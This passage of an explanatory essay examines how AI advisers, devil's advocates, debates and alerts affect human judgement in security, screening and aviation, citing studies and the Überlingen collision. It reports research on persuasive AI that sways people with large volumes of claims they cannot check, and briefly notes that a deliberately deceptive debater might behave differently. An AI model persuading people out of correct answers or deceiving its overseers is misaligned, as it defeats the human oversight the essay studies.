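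No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI's wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy came mainly from familiar kinds of case rather than from defendants the AI was unprepared to judge. The devil's advocate knew what the AI had predicted but not what its training data lacked, so it could not point out that gap. Participants who had the most accurate version rated their own performance lowest. Some people stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself.

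The version that posted three objections to the AI at the start was the closest to a critic, although it had to object every time. It did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that a person can judge a dispute she could not settle alone.

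Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of a model, both with access to the story, argued for different answers over three rounds, using no more than 900 words in total. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those quotations.

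Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser, and 88% after a debate. The single adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the exchange. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

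An analyst may be in a similar position if an AI has searched thousands of intercepted messages and she has read a few dozen. But a matching quotation proves only that a document contains certain words. If the other army planted a message about an exercise, a debater could quote it accurately to support the wrong conclusion.

Later experiments found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after sessions with a single adviser.

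Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no hidden text to quote. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a lone adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The results support Khan's finding that debate is better than a lone adviser, but they also suggest that the 88% depended on the debaters having a text that settled the question.

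Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying right answers. Two models that do poorly on questions about military exercises would therefore be of little use to an analyst who knows the subject well. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, which would then go unchallenged.

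Having another AI judge the debate could save time, but the effect on accuracy depends on the model. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Extra staff time may be better spent having several people judge the same debate separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

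### Arguing people out of right answers

The main objection to these systems is that a persuasive one can talk people out of correct answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current models are. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, each at least a semi-finalist in a major international competition, who had time to prepare and could earn large bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

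The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it produces. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were inaccurate. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but an analyst has to decide the same day.

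Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, so this study can't show how often people abandon a right answer, but the COVID-19 experiment can. In some of its sessions, the lone adviser happened to argue against the judge's first answer, much as a devil's advocate would. The table applies the correction and retention rates from the research on verdicts to these sessions and to the debates. The debate rates follow from the changes of answer that Rahman and colleagues report.

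| What the judge heard | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing against the judge's answer | 75% | 49% | 124% |
| Two advisers debating | 45% | 85% | 130% |

Both totals are above the 100% that random switching would produce, so people could partly tell good arguments from bad. But the lone opponent still persuaded half of the judges who had started with the right answer to change it. Debate corrected fewer wrong answers but also overturned far fewer right ones.

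At those rates, a lone opponent lowers accuracy for anyone who starts out right more than about 60% of the time. For debate, the threshold is about 75%. Experts would probably keep more of their right answers than these judges did, which would raise both thresholds. But suppose only one in 50 columns like the one in the example is preparing to attack. An analyst who assumes every column is going to an exercise is right 98% of the time, and a persuasive opponent could easily cause many false alarms for each attack it helped her catch. Her government might accept the false alarms for a while, but it could also learn to ignore her.

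Debate makes this problem worse in one respect, because it gives both sides equal space. Equal space suited experiments that set one right answer against one wrong one. But a well-argued case on each side could make the chances look even to the analyst, who would also need to see how rarely such columns attack.

Debate researchers can reply that persuasive skill is dangerous mainly when nobody argues back. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by generating several drafts of each argument and choosing the most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing a lone adviser. In debates, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent, probably because that side had better quotations to use.

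This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the opponent having room to answer. A debater that makes 37 claims can hide a false one among them. Khan's limit of 150 words per argument and Carro's limit of 100 may therefore have affected the results, although neither team set out to test that. Khan and colleagues also caution that their models had received training that tends to make them honest, so a deliberately deceptive model might behave differently.

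### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI avoids some of this danger because it doesn't defend a conclusion. Intelligence analysts have long used a similar manual method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then judges how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. She sets aside items that fit all the explanations equally well and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

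Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a computer version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. The weight of an item is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so the analyst can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. The invented figures below show how this would work for the column if an exercise and an attack were the only possibilities.

| Evidence | Present before attacks | Present before exercises | Likelihood ratio for an attack |
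|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks drive towards the border | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| The government has announced an exercise | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| A field hospital travels with the column | 60% | 10% | 6 |

The tanks are the most alarming item, but they don't change the odds of an attack. If the three items are independent, they triple the odds, from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 17. The result depends almost entirely on the field hospital, so the analyst knows to look for it in the next satellite image. An army that understood her method could leave the hospital behind, or send one on every exercise until its presence was no longer evidence of an attack.

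In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied less on the AI, though they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it than people who received a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images, with a tool that shows which features count for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

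The main drawback is the effort required, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which kind of adviser they preferred, only three chose one that announces an answer and then defends it, but people may choose differently at the end of a long shift. Miller recommends the design for infrequent, important decisions with time to explore the options, which fits the analyst's work much better than a baggage officer's.

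The analyst can also leave out the right explanation. If she asks only about an exercise and a show of force, a tool that only evaluates her hypotheses may never mention an attack, while a devil's advocate would raise that possibility.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Intelligence services have also assigned people to disagree. In October 1973, Egypt used a military exercise to hide its preparations for a surprise attack on Israel. Israel's military intelligence later set up a unit to argue against the service's prevailing assessments.

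Psychologist Charlan Nemeth has questioned whether this kind of dissent works. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, measuring the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three, including one who actually held the view they were assigned to argue.

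This may be partly because people play devil's advocate unconvincingly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research in which people struggled to argue for positions they didn't hold, and colleagues came to dislike them for constantly objecting. A language model can argue either side fluently, and a team's resentment of it doesn't harm anyone's career. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

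But acting can't explain everything. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants all read the same dissenting arguments about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Some believed the dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had assigned the role. According to Nemeth and colleagues, an earlier comparison like this found that assigned dissent mainly led people to strengthen their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking in a way that role-play doesn't.

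People may discount a machine for the same reason if they know it has to object. Chiang's participants knew they were talking to a devil's advocate, and it had little effect when it opposed the group's majority. But the lone adviser in the COVID-19 experiment argued for an assigned position and still changed half of the right answers it opposed. None of these experiments compared the effect of the same machine objections when people were and weren't told that the machine had to object, so the size of any discount is unknown.

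It is sensible to give a devil's advocate's objections somewhat less weight, because it objects whether or not there is an error. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told the model not to reveal what type of intervention it was making. Hiding this might make people listen, but an analyst who didn't know that the system always objects could take its objection as evidence of an error.

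A critic that can stay silent is closer to a sincere dissenter. If it objects to most wrong conclusions and few right ones, its objection is evidence that the conclusion is wrong, even before the analyst reads it. An organisation could measure both rates by testing the critic on past cases with known outcomes.

Machines could also relay people's sincere objections. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a system that let a junior member privately send an argument to an AI, which presented it to the group as its own. This protects the dissenter's identity but also hides from the group that one of its members believes the objection.

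### Premise 3 when the second source gives reasons

Arguments support premise 3 better than verdicts without reasons do, especially when two sides answer each other and the operator can check what they cite. The case is strongest when the judgement is slow and difficult, the operator is unsure, and the debaters have read material that she hasn't. The analyst with the column of tanks may well be in that position.

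A baggage officer doesn't have time for sessions like Rahman's, which took about 11 minutes each. At that pace, debating the 4,754 clearances that the second AI disputed in the checkpoint example would take about 870 hours, and opening the bags would be quicker. A critic that marks one part of the X-ray for the officer to recheck would suit the work better, but it still needs a direct test.

A devil's advocate is of doubtful value on its own. Chiang's experiment found no significant reduction in over-reliance on wrong predictions, and a more persuasive model could do more harm to an analyst who is usually right. It is safer to have the devil's advocate suggest possibilities for the analyst to investigate than to let it make the last argument before she decides.

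Even the results for debate need testing in security work, because the judges were mostly members of the public and nobody had planted false evidence for the debaters to quote.

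## When and how a contradiction should appear

The effect of a contradiction depends partly on when the operator sees it. People tend to follow a machine's answer if they see it first, but to keep their own if they have already answered. An organisation can therefore change how operators use a source by changing when they see its answer, without improving the source.

### Five sequences at a passport desk

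Suppose a border officer compares a traveller's face with his passport photo, and a face-matching AI compares the same two images. The traveller is using a lookalike's passport, and the AI wrongly reports a match. The officer and the AI could work in five sequences:

1. AI first: the officer sees the AI's answer beside the two faces, and then decides.
2. Human first, then AI: the officer records her answer, sees the AI's answer, and can change hers.
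3. Advice on request: the officer sees only the faces, but can press a key to see the AI's answer before she decides.
4. An alert only on disagreement: the officer records her answer, and software compares it with the AI's. If they agree, her answer stands. If they differ, she sees the AI's answer and decides again.
5. Separate judgements with a tiebreaker: the officer and the AI judge the faces without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they differ, a second officer decides without seeing the AI's answer.

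An officer who would have spotted the impostor faces a different danger in each case. If the AI goes first, its answer may stop her from looking closely. If she answers first, she has to stick to her correct answer when the AI contradicts it. If a colleague breaks ties, the colleague has to spot the impostor too.

None of the five sequences helps if the impostor fools both the AI and the officer, because they then agree. Catching the impostor would take another source that makes different mistakes. A checkpoint could time the output of a second model or sensor in the same five ways, but most experiments have used one AI and one person, so only the person's own judgement could contradict the AI.

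### Making people think first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a feature that makes people think before they accept an output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an influential test in which people made choices about nutrition with an AI's help. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people over-relied on the AI less when they had to request its explanations, or received them in some other way, than when everything appeared at once. But Buçinca and colleagues reported the results for these arrangements together, so it is unclear whether the request button alone reduced over-reliance.

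Later results have been mixed. According to Kokje and colleagues, Papenkordt (2024) found that people who requested explanations while classifying objects rejected fewer right answers but did not accept fewer wrong ones.

Thinking first can also make people cling to a bad idea. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, chess players ignored too much high-quality advice, and following their initial idea hurt weaker players more than stronger ones.

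People who have formed their own view still have to combine it with the AI's. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes how people judged chest X-rays with an AI's assessment. They treated the assessment as independent of what they saw, although both came from the same image. When the AI was uncertain, access to it made them less accurate.

### Delayed advice in face matching

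Kokje and colleagues compared AI-first advice with advice on request and with alerts only on disagreement. They asked online participants in Germany whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was a real face-matching model that correctly judged 92.5% of the pairs. The top 10% of participants earned a bonus.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the rest. They pressed it on 27% of those pairs. Much like the second-opinion button in Lu's experiments, the key helped only if people suspected they needed it. When they didn't press it, they avoided many of the AI's mistakes but also missed its right answers. They followed the answers they requested more often than those that appeared automatically, probably because they were unsure when they asked. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

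In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score showing how similar the two faces were. They requested it on 20% of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. But after requesting the score they followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

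In the third experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's answer shown first, and 40 with an alert that appeared only if their first answer contradicted the AI's. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

| Error | AI first | Alert only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
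| Made the same mistake as the AI, so no alert appeared | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Both arrangements were better than working alone, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject right advice more often. The experiment with the request key fits this trade-off fairly well, but the one with alerts does not. Participants with alerts rejected fewer of the AI's right answers than those who saw the AI's answer first. Including the mistakes that raised no alert, they also ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often, on 2.82% of all pairs compared with 2.12%.

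People in the alert experiment saw advice only when they already disagreed with it, so the smaller share of advice they followed makes them look more sceptical than they were. The experiment seems to show the trade-off because of that smaller share.

When an alert did appear, people used it well. They corrected 59% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and kept 84% of their right answers when it was wrong. These rates total 143%, compared with 114% in Berger's datasets and 100% for switching at random. The total may be higher because people could look at the two faces again.

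The results on wrong advice are uncertain because each person saw only three AI errors in each condition. Half the pairs in the full set showed different men, whereas impostors are rare at a border. The participants were not passport officers, although Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research in which neither regular practice nor training improved face matching.

### Separate judgements with a tiebreaker

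Separate judgements are the only arrangement of the five that keeps the AI's answer from influencing anyone's judgement. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons.

The formula for its accuracy follows from the steps. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

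- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability h × a.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability h × (1 − a) × h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − h) × a × h.

Adding these gives

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h)

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is slightly better than the AI alone and much better than one person. It needs a tiebreaker in 38% of cases.

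The tiebreaker's advantage over ordinary advice depends on how people handle disagreement. In Berger's datasets, people adopted an average of 34% of right contradictions and 20% of wrong ones. At those rates, a person who saw the AI's advice would be right 75.4% of the time. At the rates from Kokje's alerts, the person would be right 81.9% of the time, and the tiebreaker would add less than one percentage point.

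The procedure does badly when the AI is wrong because the first person and the tiebreaker must then both be right, which happens only 49% of the time in this example. One person working alone would be right 70% of the time, and a person with advice 56%, at Berger's average rates. In the actual data, the procedure gained 10 points over advice when the AI was right and lost about 12 when it was wrong. The gain outweighed the loss because the AIs were usually right.

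In the example, the person and the AI are both wrong in 6% of cases, and no one reviews those cases again. If both were wrong in 12% of cases, and the AI's mistakes misled the tiebreaker just as often, accuracy would fall to about 79%, slightly below that of the AI alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the same procedure, finds that even when errors are correlated, the procedure at least matches a majority vote among people if the AI is as accurate as they are. But an organisation that already has the AI also needs to know whether the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone.

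Berger's results are reconstructions, so they leave out anything that would change once people worked this way. For example, officers might look less carefully if they knew a colleague would settle disputes.

The procedure's advantage over advice also depends on the tiebreaker. With a tiebreaker from the best-performing third, the procedure beat advice by 17 points when the first person was from the weakest third and by 5.6 points when the first person was from the best third. With a weak tiebreaker, the procedure did slightly worse than advice. An organisation should therefore give disputes to its best people, if it can spare them for between a fifth and a half of all cases.

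### When a miss costs far more than a search

An accuracy score counts a missed bomb and a needless search as one error each. The next table counts them separately, on the assumption that the officer is 70% accurate and the AI 80% accurate on both threats and harmless bags.

| Rule | Threats missed, out of 100 | Harmless bags searched, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the officer | 30 | 30 |
| Follow the AI | 20 | 20 |
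| Let a tiebreaker settle disputes | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Search every bag that either one flags | 6 | 44 |

The tiebreaker clears 11.4 threats that either the officer or the AI had found. Searching every disputed bag would catch them, but with one threat per 1,000 bags, it would take about 2,300 extra searches to catch each one. If one bag in ten contained a threat, it would take only 21 extra searches.

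The tiebreaker procedure is therefore a poor choice when a search is possible and missing a threat would be much worse than searching unnecessarily. A quick swab of each disputed bag would be better than a vote, if the swab can detect the suspected threat. A tiebreaker makes more sense when both kinds of error are serious and nobody can get more evidence, as with a disputed face match from an old video.

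The procedure caught more of the positive cases in Berger's data, and in half of the datasets it also correctly cleared more of the negative ones. But positive cases were common in several of these datasets. Half the videos in the deepfake test, for example, were fakes. The gain also depended on the AI being right, so the procedure would not help with the ten threats that the checkpoint AI cleared, each of which two officers in a row would have to notice.

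### A safety net in German breast screening

In breast screening, as in baggage screening, trained people search many images for a rare danger. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* what happened when radiologists in daily practice received alerts when the AI disagreed with them. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

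Two radiologists read each woman's scans separately, and a panel discussed the case if either radiologist found the scans suspicious. Radiologists could use a viewer with a "safety net" for scans that an AI rated highly suspicious. They first read the scan without seeing that rating. If they judged it unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

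At least one radiologist used this viewer for 260,739 women. The table follows the safety net through their examinations.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist cleared it and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

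Radiologists saw alerts on about 0.9% of examinations. Roughly one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in this group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were an early form that does not always become dangerous.

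The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, which may have spared some women needless tests but may also have left some cancers undetected. Eisemann and colleagues expected two to three years of follow-up to show which rejections were correct. Cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed would also come to light only later.

After statistical adjustment, the group with AI support had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. But radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so examinations were not randomly assigned to the groups. Some radiologists used it mainly for scans that the AI had tagged "normal", and the researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. The authors' affiliations include Vara, which makes the AI.

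The "normal" tags make it harder to credit PRAIM's overall result to the safety net, because radiologists saw the tags before reading the scans. The study therefore combined AI clearances shown before the reading with alerts on disagreement. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. A checkpoint where misses are the main concern could adopt the safety net without the tags.

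### Whether to name a different answer

An alert can simply prompt the operator to look again, or it can name a different answer. The two differ little when there are only two possible answers, because an officer who clears a suitcase and then gets an alert knows that the AI would have flagged it. The choice matters more for a network analyst, who may have dozens of possible explanations for an odd connection.

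Chess players also have many options, and a computer can judge their moves almost perfectly. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* summarises an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues from INSEAD, Wharton and the University of Pennsylvania. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it indicated only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

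Both kinds of help were better than none. Showing players the best move improved their choice at the critical moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. An alert without a move improved the immediate choice less but led to stronger play afterwards. The alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players got less.

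Poulidis and colleagues think the explicit move interrupted players' thinking and left them less prepared for what came next. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, also suggest that the best move may depend on follow-up moves the player can't find. A network analyst who follows a correct instruction to disconnect a server could have either problem when the attacker responds.

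The chess signals marked important moments, not mistakes a player had already made, so they were not contradictions. They were also highly accurate, whereas a contradicting source in security work may be wrong most of the time. A wrong prompt to look again wastes a little time, but a wrong explicit answer can lead the operator away from the right one. This is a reason to give skilled staff who have time to investigate an alert without an answer. A mark on the suspicious part of an image, as in PRAIM, is a useful compromise because it directs the operator to evidence she can check.

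### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they accumulate, especially when most of them are false. It often leads to the neglect of automation that Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts, but those alerts were rare and fairly often right. In the checkpoint example, the second AI disputes 4,754 clearances, and only one in 528 of those bags contains a threat. An officer could open bags for days without finding anything, and might reasonably stop taking the alerts seriously.

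Part of the difference comes from the base rate, because cancer was about six times as common in PRAIM as threats are in the example. The alert threshold also matters, and PRAIM's developers set the safety net to react to only about 1.5% of scans. If the checkpoint raised its second AI's alert threshold so that it flagged half of the ten missed threats and 0.1% of the harmless bags, it would produce about 100 alerts, five of them real. Four more threats would get past the second AI than before, but officers would have more than 4,600 fewer alerts to check. If they had begun to ignore the frequent alerts, they might have missed those four threats anyway.

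A threshold that works in testing may not work at a real checkpoint. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers moved from stored scans to live ones at 12 sites, the data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

Alerts also take time to resolve. The median reading time in PRAIM was 99 seconds for safety-net scans, 69 seconds longer than for scans without a tag or rating. If each disputed bag took an extra 69 seconds, the 4,754 alerts would add about 91 hours and the 100 stricter alerts less than two hours. This estimate is rough because the safety-net scans may have been harder to read anyway.

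Under severe time pressure, a prompt to think again has little value. Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions instead, such as a warning that tells a pilot how to avoid a collision, as long as the instructions are reliable. Kokje and colleagues similarly suggest showing the AI's answer first where saving time matters more than catching its errors. But Patriot crews had little time and an explicit machine identification, and they approved firing on friendly aircraft. A contradiction should therefore still appear when time is short, but it should be brief and specific.

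### Matching the sequence to the task

No experiment has compared all five sequences in security work, so the following matches are judgements from indirect evidence.

| Task | Suitable sequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening bags | Officer first, with an alert if she clears a bag that the AI rates highly suspicious | The officer can search a disputed bag |
| Checking passports | Officer first, with an alert only on disagreement | She can look at the faces again and question the traveller |
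| Confirming a watchlist match | Separate judgements, with a tiebreaker for disputes | A false match can lead to an arrest, and more evidence may not be available |
| Sorting network alerts | AI first, with a second source checking some of what it dismisses | Nobody can review every event |
| Assessing intelligence | Analyst first, then AI, with further evidence on request | She has time to form and revise her own view |
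| Identifying aircraft | AI first, with any conflicting sensor reading shown at once | The crew may have only seconds |

If a person has to judge before the AI does, someone must examine every case, which is possible with passports but not with millions of network events. When a machine has to search first, an organisation can still limit the AI's influence on the person who judges afterwards. For a watchlist match, it could show an examiner the two faces without the AI's score, and mix in pairs that the AI rejected so that she doesn't know which ones it matched. EU law already requires two people to verify some biometric matches, but if both have seen the AI's answer, they may share its mistake.

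Background evidence, such as earlier satellite images or the source of a report, is best shown only on request. A serious conflict should appear automatically, because an operator who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. For example, an aircraft crew should see a conflicting reading, such as "civilian transponder signal", beside the AI's identification before they fire.

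## The power to override: authority, time and responsibility

A timely contradiction helps only if the operator can act on it, and premise 4 is that she can. Suppose the positive swab result reaches the baggage officer in time and she decides that someone should open the suitcase. Whether the suitcase still gets onto the aircraft depends on the equipment, the rules and the people around her.

### Seven conditions for an override

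An effective override needs information, time, skill, authority, a working control, a safe state to fall back on and protection from blame. In each row of the table, the same officer lacks only one of these.

| Missing condition | What happens to the suitcase |
|---|---|
| Information | The swab result goes to a laboratory log, and the officer's screen shows only the AI's clearance |
| Time | The result reaches her after the aircraft has taken off |
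| Skill | She opens the suitcase but does not recognise the sheet of explosive in its lining |
| Authority | Only a supervisor may open locked luggage, and he tells her to let it go |
| A working control | She presses the stop button, but a software fault keeps the belt running |
| A safe state | The belt stops, but the checkpoint has nowhere to isolate the suitcase, which stays beside a queue of 200 people |
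| Protection from blame | She lets it go because her manager disciplined the last officer who delayed a flight over a harmless bag |

On paper, all seven checkpoints have an officer who reviews the AI's clearances.

The information an officer needs includes more than a second verdict. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' diagnoses, but AI predictions did not uniformly improve them. Similarly, the name of the substance on the swab and the traveller's occupation may help the officer more than a red light.

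Before the suitcase is out of reach, she has to notice the result, understand it, decide and press the button, and the belt has to stop. Designers can try to speed up each step, but it is often easier to give her more time, for example by keeping cleared bags in a holding area for ten minutes.

A control can also do something its user does not expect. In one of the 2003 Patriot incidents, an order meant only to ready the launchers caused them to fire, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group.

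Safe states are harder to find outside baggage screening. A network analyst who doubts an AI's warning about a hospital server may have no harmless option, because disconnecting the server cuts doctors off from patient records and leaving it connected may let an attack spread.

An override needs all seven conditions. If each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven hold only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). In practice, the conditions often fail together. For example, a short-staffed night shift can leave an officer with less time, no supervisor and a broken button that nobody has repaired.

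### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He kept having to move to a second radar screen ten feet away to handle a late arrival at another airport. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, maintenance work had also left him without visual conflict warnings or the main telephone line, and someone had programmed the backup line incorrectly.

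A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own display and tried three times to call Zurich, but the telephone link was not working. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice in each cockpit announces which way to go. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

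| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts to give an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begin to descend, and TCAS announces "climb" | TCAS announces "descend", and the crew comply about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the instructor replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
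| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS announces a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS announces a faster climb, and the copilot objects again | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The copilot who objected had no assigned role on the flight. The BFU considered the instructor who answered him to be in command, but the airline's documents named the pilot beside the instructor as commander. The controller had also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

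Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS gave the Tupolev crew its first instruction to climb, which was correct and contradicted the controller. The crew had working controls but no clear rule that allowed them to disobey the controller. Their aircraft's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the FAA reports that the investigators concluded each crew had followed its own procedures.

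The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew followed that instruction even after TCAS called for a climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, came a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

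### Deciding in advance which source prevails

MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog post, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan might also have worked. The Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet by impact, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have been about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one.

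In November 2003, ICAO gave TCAS instructions precedence over a controller's. It had good reason to, because TCAS issues an instruction only when ordinary separation is failing, coordinates both aircraft, and does not depend on the control centre. The controller did not know what TCAS had announced, and he was busy at the other screen when the Boeing's crew reported their descent. Under a rule that people always outrank machines, his instruction would have taken precedence even though it was wrong.

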